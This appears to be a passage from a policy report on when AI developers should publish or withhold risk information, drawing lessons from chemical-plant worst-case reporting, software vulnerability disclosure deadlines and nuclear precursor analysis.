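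Shapiro and Siegel also consider general information, such as data on the loads carried by power lines, which both sides can search for weaknesses that neither has found. Whether publishing it helps attackers or defenders depends on which side searches faster. They expected the government's side to be faster because it can draw on universities and companies, while a small underground group can do hardly any research. That was a reasonable assumption in 2010, but it is weaker now that a small group might be able to use an AI model that finds flaws by itself.

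### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality leaves out time. Suppose d is 30%, the risk is spread evenly over the year and attackers benefit from publication immediately, but defenders remove none of the risk until they install a fix. Publication then does more harm than good over the year if the fix takes longer than four months. This is one reason to tell a software maker about a flaw before telling the public.

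It also treats the target as fixed. Shapiro and Siegel point out that protecting one site can send attackers to another. If hospitals improve their security after a warning and criminals turn to water companies, society gains less than the hospitals do.

Another option, besides publication and silence, is to warn the software maker privately. This might raise the chance of attack by only 0.0005 and still let defenders remove 25% of the expected loss. Expected harm would then be 0.0205 × 0.75 × L, or about 0.0154L, which is lower than the 0.0175L from publication. Shapiro and Siegel therefore recommend asking what full openness would add to selective sharing.

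Publication has benefits besides security, such as scientific progress and the ability to hold companies to account. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave these out of their test, so a fact that fails it may still be worth publishing.

The hardest problem is that people rarely know a or d. There is some evidence for software, where *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks spread faster after full disclosure of a flaw than after limited disclosure. But even in computer security, it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack, as the legal scholar Peter Swire agreed in a reply to the security blogger Adam Shostack. The inequality is still useful in an argument, because a company that wants secrecy has to say which attackers publication would help, and critics who want publication have to say which defenders would act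 on it.

Some catastrophic-risk factors, such as correlated failures, involve no attacker. Reporting that many hospitals rely on one model adds little to the danger, so almost any improvement in defence justifies it. The case for secrecy is therefore mainly about deliberate misuse, although Shevlane and Dafoe note that careless users can also pick up a dangerous technology from a publication.

### Sorting what AI developers know

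Without reliable numbers, a developer can at least ask whether each side would gain a lot or a little. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, uses a grid of this kind. Openness suits information that mainly helps defenders, as the advocates of open-source software believe of their code. Secrecy suits information that mainly helps attackers, such as military plans. Information that helps both a lot is a candidate for selective sharing. For AI, the approach gives roughly these results:

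| Information | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of a dangerous capability | Usually low | High if they can prepare | Usually publish |
| Test scores | Low to moderate | High | Publish at release; tell the regulator earlier |
| Test questions | High for some biology, otherwise low | Moderate | Publish a harmless sample |
| Methods of eliciting the capability | High | High for other testers | Publish the effort made; share the methods privately |
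| Gaps in safeguards | High until fixed | High for those who can fix them | Share privately, then publish after a fix |
| Security of model weights | High | Low outside the company | Show details to auditors or government |
| Governance failures | Usually very low | High for regulators, boards and voters | Publish |

**Dangerous capabilities.** *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that general details about risks can be public without undermining security, especially if other AI systems have already shown the same risks. The first announcement of a new ability is harder to justify, and the case depends on the field. News of a better hacking model can prompt companies to install updates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity, so defenders there could do less in response to a similar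 announcement.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. It argues that good reporting helps governments avoid both too much caution and too little, and gives society time to prepare. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers what the two countries' AI institutes should tell their counterparts abroad. She warns that leaked results could steer hostile groups towards research they would otherwise have ignored. She would withhold results by default before a model's release, partly because a leak could help the developer's competitors, and decide case by case afterwards.

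Developers also have to decide how much of the reasoning that connects a score to a disaster to publish. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to others than its raw numbers, which may be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. So a developer could describe the chain of events it fears without giving its estimate for every step.

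McCaslin and colleagues ask for one example test question with the model's response, so that readers can see what the test measures. If the details are sensitive, the developer should show them to an independent body such as AISI and print a statement from that body in its own report. Publishing every question could also spoil the test, since later models might train on the answers.

Elicitation methods are the prompts, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out everything a model can do. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to describe these methods in sufficient detail, because a low score may only mean that the testers didn't try very hard. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive, and Thurnherr says that leaked methods could help people misuse models. A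 developer could publish the number of attempts, the tools available and whether safeguards were on, while withholding the prompts that worked. Readers could then judge how serious the test was, though they couldn't repeat it.

**Gaps in safeguards.** *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a proposal for system cards, recommends publishing a system's design, evaluation methods, governance and general hazards, but sharing the prompts that got past its safeguards and the exact settings of its filters only through trusted channels. Restricting those details seems right, but only temporarily. Swire observes that secrecy works poorly when attackers can probe a defence easily and repeatedly. Anyone with an account can keep testing a chatbot's filters, so the developer should expect others to find the gap. The developer can often fix the gap on its own servers and then publish the details, but it can't fix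 copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

**Security of model weights.** The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so a thief who copies them has the model. Secrecy is much easier to justify here. Swire contrasts a software developer, who must reveal a lot about the code so that others will trust it, with a military base, where nobody expects the booby traps to be revealed. Outsiders can't repair a company's network, so publishing its weak points mostly helps thieves. Thurnherr would withhold detailed reports of break-ins at frontier developers even from most foreign AI institutes. A company can still tell the public what security standard it claims to meet and who has checked.

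News of a governance failure, such as an executive overruling the safety team or the company skipping a promised test, is much more useful to a regulator or a board than to an attacker, who can do very little with it. Some failures would help attackers, such as a failure to screen staff who can copy the model's weights, and the company should fix these before announcing them.

For several of these kinds of information, developers can still publish more without giving up much security. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argued in 2025 that the industry had not yet reached the point where more transparency required sacrificing security or something else. A developer that publishes neither its scores nor its governance failures could reveal a good deal before it risked helping attackers.

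### The costs of keeping details back

Secrecy can hide a weakness from people who would have fixed it. Shapiro and Siegel describe a US border programme that used fingerprints to stop known terrorists. Two researchers working from published data on fingerprint readers found that terrorists could evade the system by making their prints harder to read. They proposed scanning more fingers when the prints were poor, and the programme moved to adopt a version of this. Its managers had never considered the problem, so they would not have known to send the data to someone who could solve it. Tiered disclosure has the same limitation, because the sender must guess in advance who can help.

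Even those able to fix a danger may not act when they are told about it. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised its description of the attackers that power plants must be able to defeat. According to Shapiro and Siegel, it left out some weapons that intelligence assessments considered a threat, because the industry thought defending against them would cost too much. Electricity companies got serious about stockpiling spare parts for vulnerable substations only after many published articles had drawn attention to the danger. These cases are a good argument for telling the public that a serious weakness exists and whether anyone has fixed it, but a weaker one for publishing a method of attack, since voters can put pressure on a company without knowing the method.

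A company may also cite security when it wants to avoid embarrassment. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) treats the security and competitive motives for secrecy as largely independent. The term "information hazard" makes them easy to confuse, because Bostrom's list of hazards includes embarrassment and the loss of intellectual property. In its safety framework, Microsoft promises to publish information about its models "with care taken to minimize information hazards" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Anthropic has promised to release key information without "sensitive details". Both promises are reasonable, but readers can't tell from either one what kind of harm the company is trying to avoid.

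McCaslin and colleagues cite a warning from the drug industry, where Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, exposing many patients to heart risks. No attacker could have used those data. A useful test of any omission is therefore to ask what somebody could do with the missing passage that they couldn't already do.

Auditors can check passages that the public hasn't seen, as the Berkeley guidance suggests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for such audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and they can rule out serious deception only at the highest level. The top two levels aren't feasible yet. An auditor today can say that a redaction looks justified, but can't be sure they have seen everything that matters.

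Confidential information can still leak, and Thurnherr argues that each additional recipient makes this more likely. If ten organisations each had an independent 2% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. Suppose a leaked file would raise the chance of an attack by 0.005, as publication did in the earlier example. Since a leak may not happen, the average rise is about 0.0009, so the recipients need to remove just 4% of the expected loss to make sharing worthwhile. But if the file includes a working attack that would raise the chance by 0.05, they need to remove 31%. This supports leaving instructions for an attack out of the regulator's version of a report, as in the Astra example.

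Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some members of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that companies especially worried about security could give evaluators only high-level information about internal tests. Sharing less detail reduces what a thief can steal but makes the company's claims harder to check.

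Theft can be worse than publication in one respect, because the thieves learn about a weakness while most defenders don't. A regulator that loses a file should quickly warn the people at risk. It may prefer not to, and Swire notes that the constraints on government secrecy are weak. A law that requires companies to report to a regulator should therefore also require the regulator to report its own leaks.

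## What publication did to security at chemical plants and in software

The inequality for when to publish depends on how much attackers and defenders each gain, and for AI both are mostly guesswork. Chemical companies and software makers have faced the same choice for decades. US officials decided to keep the most detailed information about chemical plants off the internet, while the software industry settled on publishing most flaws after a delay. The effects have been measured much better for software than for chemicals.

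### How a chemical plant reports its worst case

In 1984 a chemical leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded with several laws, and under one of them the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up its Risk Management Program in 1996. A site must take part if it holds more than a set quantity of any chemical on the EPA's list of toxic and flammable substances. According to the EPA's *Fact Sheet*, the program covers about 11,500 sites, including oil refineries, water treatment works, food manufacturers and farm suppliers.

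Each site sends the EPA a risk management plan covering its possible accidents, accident history, safety measures and emergency arrangements. Apart from a prose summary, the plan is mostly tick-boxes and numbers.

The EPA and Department of Justice's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), a proposed rule on who could see these plans, describes how a company works out its worst case. The company assumes that it loses the largest amount of the chemical held in any one tank or pipe, in a light wind of 1.5 metres a second and very stable air, so that a gas disperses slowly. It may count passive protection, such as a wall around the tank, but not equipment that needs power or an operator. Under the EPA's rules, it assumes that a toxic gas all escapes in ten minutes, so a 90-ton rail car of chlorine would release 9 tons a minute. The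 company then uses a computer model or a lookup table to find the distance at which the gas stops being dangerous, and reports how many people live within that distance and whether there are schools or hospitals there.

The result overstates the likely harm, because the wind would carry the gas in one direction and the count covers the whole circle. Companies therefore also describe a more likely accident, in which they may take active safety equipment into account. But every company's worst case uses the same unrealistic assumptions, so a resident or an inspector can compare two plants. AI developers have no common method, so one developer's worst case can look milder than another's only because that developer chose a milder scenario.

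### Why the worst cases stayed off the internet

The EPA had intended to put the plans online, as many members of its advisory committee recommended. The FBI and other security agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search for targets without leaving a trace. The EPA agreed to leave out the worst-case sections, but freedom-of-information law might still have forced it to release them in electronic form. In August 1999 Congress passed the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), which exempted those sections from freedom-of-information requests for at least a year. During that year the government had to assess how much posting them would increase the risk of terrorism and how much disclosure would encourage companies to prevent accidents.

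The Justice Department assessed the terrorism risk. No terrorist or other criminal had yet managed to cause a chemical release at an industrial site in the United States, although police had stopped two plots in the previous two years. Foreign armies and terrorist groups had succeeded in other countries, using bombs. The department ranked the information by its value to an attacker:

- Most valuable were the consequences, meaning how far the chemical would travel and who was within reach, because an attacker could use them to compare thousands of sites and pick the worst.
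- The chemical, the quantity and the way a release might start carried a smaller but appreciable risk.
- Safety equipment carried the least, partly because much of that information was already public.

In the chemical plans, the sensitive part was how serious the danger was, because the plans amounted to a list of targets. This is a problem for the usual advice on AI, which is to publish how serious a danger is and keep the method secret. A register of which hospitals depend on which model would also identify targets, whereas a developer's statement that its model is good at hacking does not. The case for publishing everything about correlated failures is therefore weaker than it first appears. The public could learn how many hospitals share a model without learning their names.

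The EPA concluded that disclosure would probably reduce the number and severity of accidents significantly, because neighbours, journalists and officials would put pressure on companies. Over five years, the sites in the program had reported about 1,900 serious accidents, which killed 33 people, injured 8,300 and forced 221,000 to evacuate or take shelter.

Neither assessment quantified its conclusion, which several commenters on the proposal called a fundamental flaw. The Department of Justice and EPA replied in the final rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), that they lacked the data. A rough calculation shows how hard the problem was. The reported accidents killed 6.6 people a year, so if publicity had prevented a tenth of those deaths, it would have saved 0.66 lives a year. That gain would be canceled if publicity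 also raised the yearly chance of an attack that killed 1,000 people by about 1 in 1,500, and nobody could have measured so small a change. The calculation leaves out injuries and the possibility that a company under public pressure would store less of a chemical, which would leave less for an accident or an attacker to release.

The agencies decided against open access for two reasons. They expected a deliberate chemical release to be far larger than an accidental one, and they pointed out that terrorists could use the data immediately, while public pressure would take time to make plants safer.

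### Supervised reading rooms

The compromise was a network of at least 50 federal reading rooms. A visitor can read the worst-case sections for up to ten sites a month and take notes, but can't copy or remove anything. The agencies proposed that staff check each visitor's identity and record which sites they asked about, partly because criminals prefer to hide their activities. The agencies accepted that somebody might post handwritten notes online, but judged that compiling a large database this way would take too much effort and that readers would trust it less than a government file.

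An online service partly fills the gap by letting people enter an address and find out whether an accident at a plant might reach it, without showing them the worst-case data. Something similar could work for AI. A hospital could ask a regulator whether a newly discovered weakness affects the products it uses, and the regulator could answer without publishing a list of everyone affected.

The agencies already had evidence that few people would make a special trip. Local emergency committees held information on hazardous chemicals at about 560,000 sites, and the public asked for it about 3,500 times a year, or roughly once per committee. People were at least 250 times more likely to look at environmental data on Scorecard, a website where the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund ranked local polluters and explained the health effects, than to ask a committee. In a proposal published in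 the Federal Register (2026), the EPA conceded that even large states have few reading rooms, and that these are generally far from the communities at risk.

Secrecy also discouraged people who were entitled to the information from obtaining it. Under the 1999 Act, officials could receive the worst-case sections and tell the public what was in them, but faced fines of up to $1 million for deliberately passing on the documents themselves. The EPA found that many local officials wouldn't collect the data because they were afraid of disclosing it by accident, even though accidental disclosure wasn't an offence. An AI law that imposed large fines on hospital staff for repeating a confidential warning could have the same effect.

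### The data tool that the EPA published and withdrew

The 1999 Act restricts only the worst-case sections, and the EPA has repeatedly changed its rules on the rest. In 2017 it required companies to give chemical hazard information to anyone who asked. It dropped that rule in 2019, citing terrorism, and brought back a narrower one in 2024 for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a site.

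In March 2024 the EPA also launched a public data tool with a map of the sites, their chemicals, their accident histories and local emergency contacts. The EPA took it down in April 2025, after chemical industry lobbyists asked it to, according to Jacobin's *Trump’s EPA Has Made It Harder to Track Toxic Chemical Plants* (2025). In a letter asking for the tool's return, the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters (2025), a campaign group, noted that it had left out the worst-case data. In July 2026 the EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information* still listed the tool as offline while the agency considered changes.

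The EPA's February 2026 proposal would bring the tool back without the map and let people search only by county or site name. The EPA presents this as a balance between openness and security, but also writes that it is "not aware of any new data" connecting the release of such information with crime. It cites research that found no terrorist attack on North American process industries, excluding transport and pipelines, since the 1970s. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation, supported tighter limits and argued that the 2024 rule could help terrorists and hostile states choose targets. Chernila and Pacenza (2026), in *Proposed Rule Doesn’t Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities*, replied that the security case still rests on the Justice Department's assessment from 2000.

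The absence of attacks is weak evidence for either side. The complete worst-case data never went online, so nobody knows what would have happened if it had, and the tool was available for only about 13 months. Some worst-case data did become public, because many companies included it in their summaries and outside groups published their own estimates. No attack followed, which counts slightly against the more alarming predictions. But this material was patchy and hard to search, so it was less useful to an attacker than the full database would have been.

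The benefits are just as hard to see. Sites in the program reported 147 accidents in 2014 and 81 in 2023, a fall from about 12 to 7 per thousand sites. The fall happened before the data tool existed, so companies had other reasons to become safer. These figures don't show whether a public map would have made the fall steeper.

Taking the tool down did little to remove the information. The Coalition has since added the sites to its own map, which also shows how close they are to schools and hospitals, according to the Environmental Protection Network's *Public Resource*. Dropping the official map would not delay an attacker much either, since a simple program could search every county in turn. It would be a bigger obstacle for a resident who doesn't know that the nearest plant is across the county line. An AI developer would also find it hard to withdraw a detail it regretted publishing, which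 is a reason to wait briefly before publishing when in doubt.

### Whether publicity made companies cleaner

The EPA based much of its case for disclosure on the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of how much of certain toxic chemicals each industrial site releases. It started with figures for 1987, and more than 21,000 sites reported for 2024. When the EPA made its assessment in 2000, reported releases had fallen 43% since 1988, while industrial production had risen 28%.

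Investors reacted to the figures. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the EPA first published the data. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

The EPA also found that sites the press had labelled the worst polluters cut their emissions more than other sites did. Industry commenters replied that economics, technology and other pollution laws explained the cuts. Chance could also explain them, since a site with an unusually bad year is likely to improve the next year whether or not a newspaper mentions it. The EPA did find the same pattern among criticised sites with fairly low emissions, which makes chance a less convincing explanation but doesn't rule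 it out.

It is also unclear how much of the reduction was real. Companies calculate their own figures, often from estimates. *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?* (Natan and Miller, 1998) looked at sites that had reported large reductions and traced much of the change to different ways of counting waste. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared companies' reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors and found that the air had not always improved as much as the reports implied. The figures for lead and nitric acid looked particularly doubtful because their first digits did not follow the pattern usual in genuine measurements.

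A site can also disappear from the inventory while still releasing a chemical, because it only has to report the chemical if it uses more than a threshold amount. A site that cuts its use from just above the threshold to just below it seems to have cut its releases to zero. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that this could account for up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts.

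So the 43% probably reflects both cleaner production and more favorable accounting, and nobody has separated the two precisely. AI developers also measure themselves, and they can choose the tests as well as run them. If investors or journalists start ranking developers by a published safety score, the scores may improve faster than the models' actual safety. The air monitors exposed the problem in the inventory, and the equivalent for AI would be tests run by someone other than the developer.

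Better evidence comes from drinking water. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied a rule that made larger water suppliers mail their customers an annual report on water quality. In Massachusetts, these suppliers reduced violations of water standards by 30% to 44%. The reports went directly to people's homes, which fits the EPA's finding that people use information about hazards when it is easy to get.

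### Deadlines for fixing software

Software makers can often fix a flaw faster than a chemical plant can remove a hazard, and the software industry's disclosure rules depend on this. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately. The maker confirms the flaw, writes a fix and sends it to users, and the finder then publishes the details. If the maker takes too long, the finder publishes anyway. When a flaw affects many companies, a coordinator can warn all of them. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University.

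CERT normally waits 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days. If a fix comes out in that time, the team waits another 30 days before it publishes the details, so that people can install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days. In 2025 Project Zero also began to announce which product has a flaw and when the deadline expires, within a week of telling the maker. These announcements contain no technical details, but they warn other companies that build on the product to expect a fix.

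The case for a deadline is that the software's maker doesn't bear most of the losses from an attack. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled a company that decides when to release a fix and a public body that decides when to publish the flaw. Without the threat of publication, the company typically takes longer than is best for society. The threat gives it a reason to hurry, and the best deadline is often shorter than the company would like. In the model, it can also be right to publish before a fix is ready if users can protect themselves without one, for example by switching off a feature.

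Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested whether publishing a flaw makes software companies fix it faster. Using flaws recorded by CERT and by SecurityFocus, a security website, they compared how likely a maker was to release a fix at any given moment before and after the flaw became public. Publication made a fix nearly two and a half times as likely. For example, a company with a 1% chance of releasing a fix on any given day would take 100 days on average, while one with a 2.5% chance would take 40. Makers also fixed severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were faster than companies that kept their code private.

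People choose which flaws to publish early, so some of the difference may come from the flaws themselves. But the result is consistent with evidence from share prices. Telang and Wattal (2007), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, found that a software company lost about 0.6% of its market value when a flaw became public, and more if it had no fix ready.

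### What attackers did after publication

*Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) used records from honeypots, decoy computers set up to be attacked, to compare attacks on flaws that were still secret, public without a fix, and public with a fix. On average, flaws with a fix attracted the most attacks. After the researchers accounted for the passage of time, a fix for an already public flaw reduced attacks. A fix for a previously secret flaw caused a spike in attacks, which then died down.

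The spike makes sense because a fix shows attackers where the flaw was. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley et al., 2008) describes a program that compared the old and new versions of five Microsoft products and produced working attacks within minutes. A software maker therefore can't repair a flaw and also keep it secret. The danger is mainly to people who are slow to install the fix.

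Keeping a software flaw secret has its own dangers, because a few attackers may already know about it when no defender does. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before the flaws became public. The number of attacks then rose by a factor of up to 100,000, because publication informed many more attackers at the same time as the defenders.

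Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks spread faster after full disclosure, but that the total number of attacks didn't change. Full disclosure made the attacks happen earlier, when fewer people had protected themselves. The effect was larger when many flaws became public at once, perhaps because security staff were too busy to deal with them all.

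Overall, the studies support telling the maker first, publishing after a deadline and getting the fix to users quickly. Most of the data are from before automatic updates became common, so home computers are probably now at risk for less time after a fix is released. The time may not be much shorter for a hospital scanner or a power station's control system, which the owner can't simply restart.

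### When AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

The deadlines were designed for a time when an expert needed weeks to find a serious flaw. In 2026, AI models find flaws faster than people can fix them. In a small example of this, Astra came across two unknown flaws during a test of something else.

Suppose a team of volunteers can fix ten flaws a week and an AI model starts to report thirty. The queue grows by twenty a week. After seven weeks it contains 140 flaws, so a new report waits fourteen weeks, which is longer than Project Zero's 90-day deadline. If the finders keep to their deadlines, they will soon publish flaws that have no fix. The threat of publication speeds up a company that has been putting off the work, but it can't do much to speed up a team that is already working as fast as it can.

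It isn't obvious whether deadlines should now be longer or shorter. Overloaded maintainers need more time, but a delay is useful only while attackers don't know about the flaw, and they may have similar models. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied more than 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders discovered only about 6% of them within a year. That was a strong argument for longer deadlines. The figure is probably much higher for flaws that a widely available model can find, and for those a long delay mostly gives attackers more time.

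One remedy is to make fixing faster as well. In 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers planted 70 flaws, and the systems found 54 and fixed 43. Checking that a fix doesn't break anything and persuading thousands of organisations to install it may be harder than writing it. A developer that uses a model to search other people's software for flaws could reasonably send a tested fix with each report, and report the most dangerous flaws first instead of sending everything at once.

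### Which features carry over to AI

Chemical plants and software differ in whether anyone can fix the danger quickly, who is exposed, and how long the information stays useful to an attacker. AI risks sometimes resemble one and sometimes the other.

| Feature | Chemical plants | Software flaws | AI risk factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fix exists | Often slow and expensive, such as changing the process or storing less | Usually, within weeks or months | Yes for many safeguards on a hosted model; often no for a dangerous capability or a model people have downloaded |
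| The danger is local | Yes, people near the plant | No, anyone who uses the product | Rarely; dependence on a model can be specific to one organisation |
| The information goes stale | Slowly, because plants stay where they are | Yes, as users install the fix | Quickly for a fault in one model; slowly for knowledge about weapons |

The rules for disclosing software flaws fit best where the developer can make a repair, such as closing a gap in the safeguards of a model that runs on the developer's own servers. This is easier than repairing ordinary software because users don't have to install anything. As in software, whoever finds the gap can set a deadline, because the developer may otherwise put off the work. A deadline helps less if people have already downloaded the model.

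A dangerous capability is more like a tank of chlorine than a software bug, because the developer can limit access to it but can't easily remove it without making the rest of the model less useful. A 90-day deadline for publishing instructions on how to use a model to make a weapon would be pointless if nothing would be safer when the deadline passed. The public can still know that the capability exists and what the developer has done about it, just as people can check whether they live near a hazardous plant.

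Most AI risks don't fall on a small local group like the people who live within six miles of a chemical plant. Someone could use a hacking model against a target anywhere, so a national agency or an industry body has to do much of the warning. Dependence on one model is an exception, because each hospital or water company can learn about its own exposure and has little need for a list of the others.

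How long a developer withholds information should depend on how long it would be useful to an attacker. A weakness in a filter may be harmless a month after the developer replaces the filter, while a method for making a pathogen more dangerous could help an attacker for decades, whichever model produced it. When people who find software flaws withhold the details, they publish a date for releasing them, and AI developers could do the same where a fix is likely. Where a fix is not expected, developers could name the event that would lead them to release the details and have an outside auditor check each year whether it has happened.

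## How nuclear power and aviation learn about rare disasters from reported events

Chemical plants have enough accidents for officials to see whether the number is falling, but nuclear reactors almost never melt down. A regulator that waited for meltdowns would learn about the danger too late. Nuclear power and aviation therefore collect reports of smaller events, and the nuclear regulator uses these reports to estimate how close a plant came to disaster.

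### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a disaster has the same chance p of happening in every period, independently of the others. The chance of n periods without one is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the luckier a clean record would have to be. By convention, statisticians rule out values of p that would make the record less than 5% likely, so the highest value they can't rule out is the solution of:

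(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, is the approximate 95% upper bound on the rate after n periods without an event.

The United States has 95 commercial reactors, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. If they all ran for ten years without a meltdown, the record would cover 950 reactor-years, and the upper bound on the meltdown rate would be 3/950, or one per 317 reactor-years. At that rate, a meltdown would happen somewhere in the country about every three years. Few people think the risk is that high, but ten years without a meltdown can't rule it out. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 reactor-years would take 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, which is more than three centuries with today's reactors.

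The starting date matters too. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979, but starting the count the day after an accident makes the risk look too low. Including one accident in the record raises the upper bound from about 3/n to 4.7/n.

For an AI model that has been on sale for three months, the upper bound is twelve disasters a year, which is too high to be useful. A developer could count conversations instead of months. After 100 million conversations without serious harm, the bound would be three harmful conversations per 100 million. But if people held a billion conversations a day, that would still allow thirty harmful ones daily. The bound also holds only if someone would have noticed any harm and the rate stays the same, but a new version of the model may be more dangerous than the old one.

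### What nuclear operators have to report

American nuclear operators must report many events that hurt nobody. *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the deadlines for telling the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Operators must report an emergency within one hour of declaring it. They have four hours to report a shutdown that their operating rules require or an event for which they plan a press release, and eight hours to report other events, such as a condition that could have stopped a safety system from working. The NRC wants quick notice in case it has to act to protect the public or respond to public concern.

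The NRC posts these notices online. NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 26, 2026* (2026), for example, includes a non-emergency event at the McGuire plant in North Carolina that happened at 17:47 and that the plant reported at 22:30 the same day. It isn't clear how many people read the notices. When the NRC asked, two members of the public replied that they didn't regularly look at them but that keeping them available might be useful, according to NRC's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021). In NRC's *Proposed Rule* (2024), staff asked for permission to propose dropping some non-emergency notifications, but the four-hour and eight-hour deadlines were still in the regulations in July 2026.

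Most of the learning comes from the licensee event report, a written account that the operator must send the NRC within 60 days of discovering an event. *Licensee event report system*, also in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the report to cover the cause of each failure (if known), the backup equipment that was available and the steps the operator will take to prevent a repeat. The report must be clear to readers who understand reactors but don't know the plant. It must also name the manufacturer and model of every part that failed, so that other plants can check whether they have the same one.

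### From an event to a probability

A precursor is an event that completes part of the chain leading to a disaster, so it gives evidence of how likely the disaster is. In 1978 a group reviewing the first big study of reactor risk by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommended that the agency analyse precursors. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

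The disaster in question is core damage, which happens when the nuclear fuel gets too hot. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how analysts get from a written report to a probability:

1. Idaho National Laboratory compares each report with a list of warning signs, such as a loss of power from the grid or the failure of a safety system. About 85% of reports go no further.
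2. An NRC analyst looks at the rest. Sometimes a simple calculation with pessimistic assumptions is enough to show that the risk was tiny.
3. For the remaining events, the analyst takes a computer model of that plant, marks as failed whatever failed in the event, and recalculates the chance of core damage. Equipment that worked keeps a chance of failing, because it might not work next time. The analyst also considers whether the crew could have made repairs in time.
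4. A second analyst and a manager check the work. If the event is a precursor, the plant's owner has 30 days to comment before the NRC publishes the analysis.

A simplified example shows how the calculation works. A plant that loses grid power relies on two diesel generators, each with a 5% chance of failing. If both fail, the crew has a 90% chance of restoring power before the fuel overheats. The chance of core damage after losing the grid is therefore 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000. If the grid fails and one generator turns out to be broken, the chance rises to 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. The NRC calls this figure the conditional core damage probability.

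Even if the grid had stayed up, the broken generator would have raised the chance of core damage. Suppose it was broken for three months and the grid has a 3% chance of failing in a year, or 0.75% in three months. The broken generator then added 0.0075 × (0.005 − 0.00025), or about 1 in 28,000, to the chance of core damage. The NRC uses this measure for faults found before anything else goes wrong.

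An event generally counts as a precursor if either figure is at least 1 in a million. The NRC calls a precursor important at 1 in 10,000 and significant at 1 in 1,000, and it reports significant precursors to Congress. The threshold can be higher for events that begin with something like a reactor shutdown, because even a routine shutdown carries some risk. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana led to an automatic shutdown with a 6-in-a-million chance of core damage. This was below the plant's threshold of 18 in a million, so the fire didn't count as a precursor.

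In 2024, nuclear plant operators filed 165 written reports. Analysts examined 24 of them and found nine precursors, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The NRC counted a tenth precursor from an inspection, because the operator had filed no event report. Regulators therefore still need inspectors even when reporting is mandatory.

Over the ten years to 2024 there were 74 precursors, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of grid power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A regulator that only counted events would have given those two the same weight as each of the other 72. The NRC (2026) told Congress that no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal 2025 met its criteria for an "abnormal occurrence", which is reassuring but offers little to learn from.

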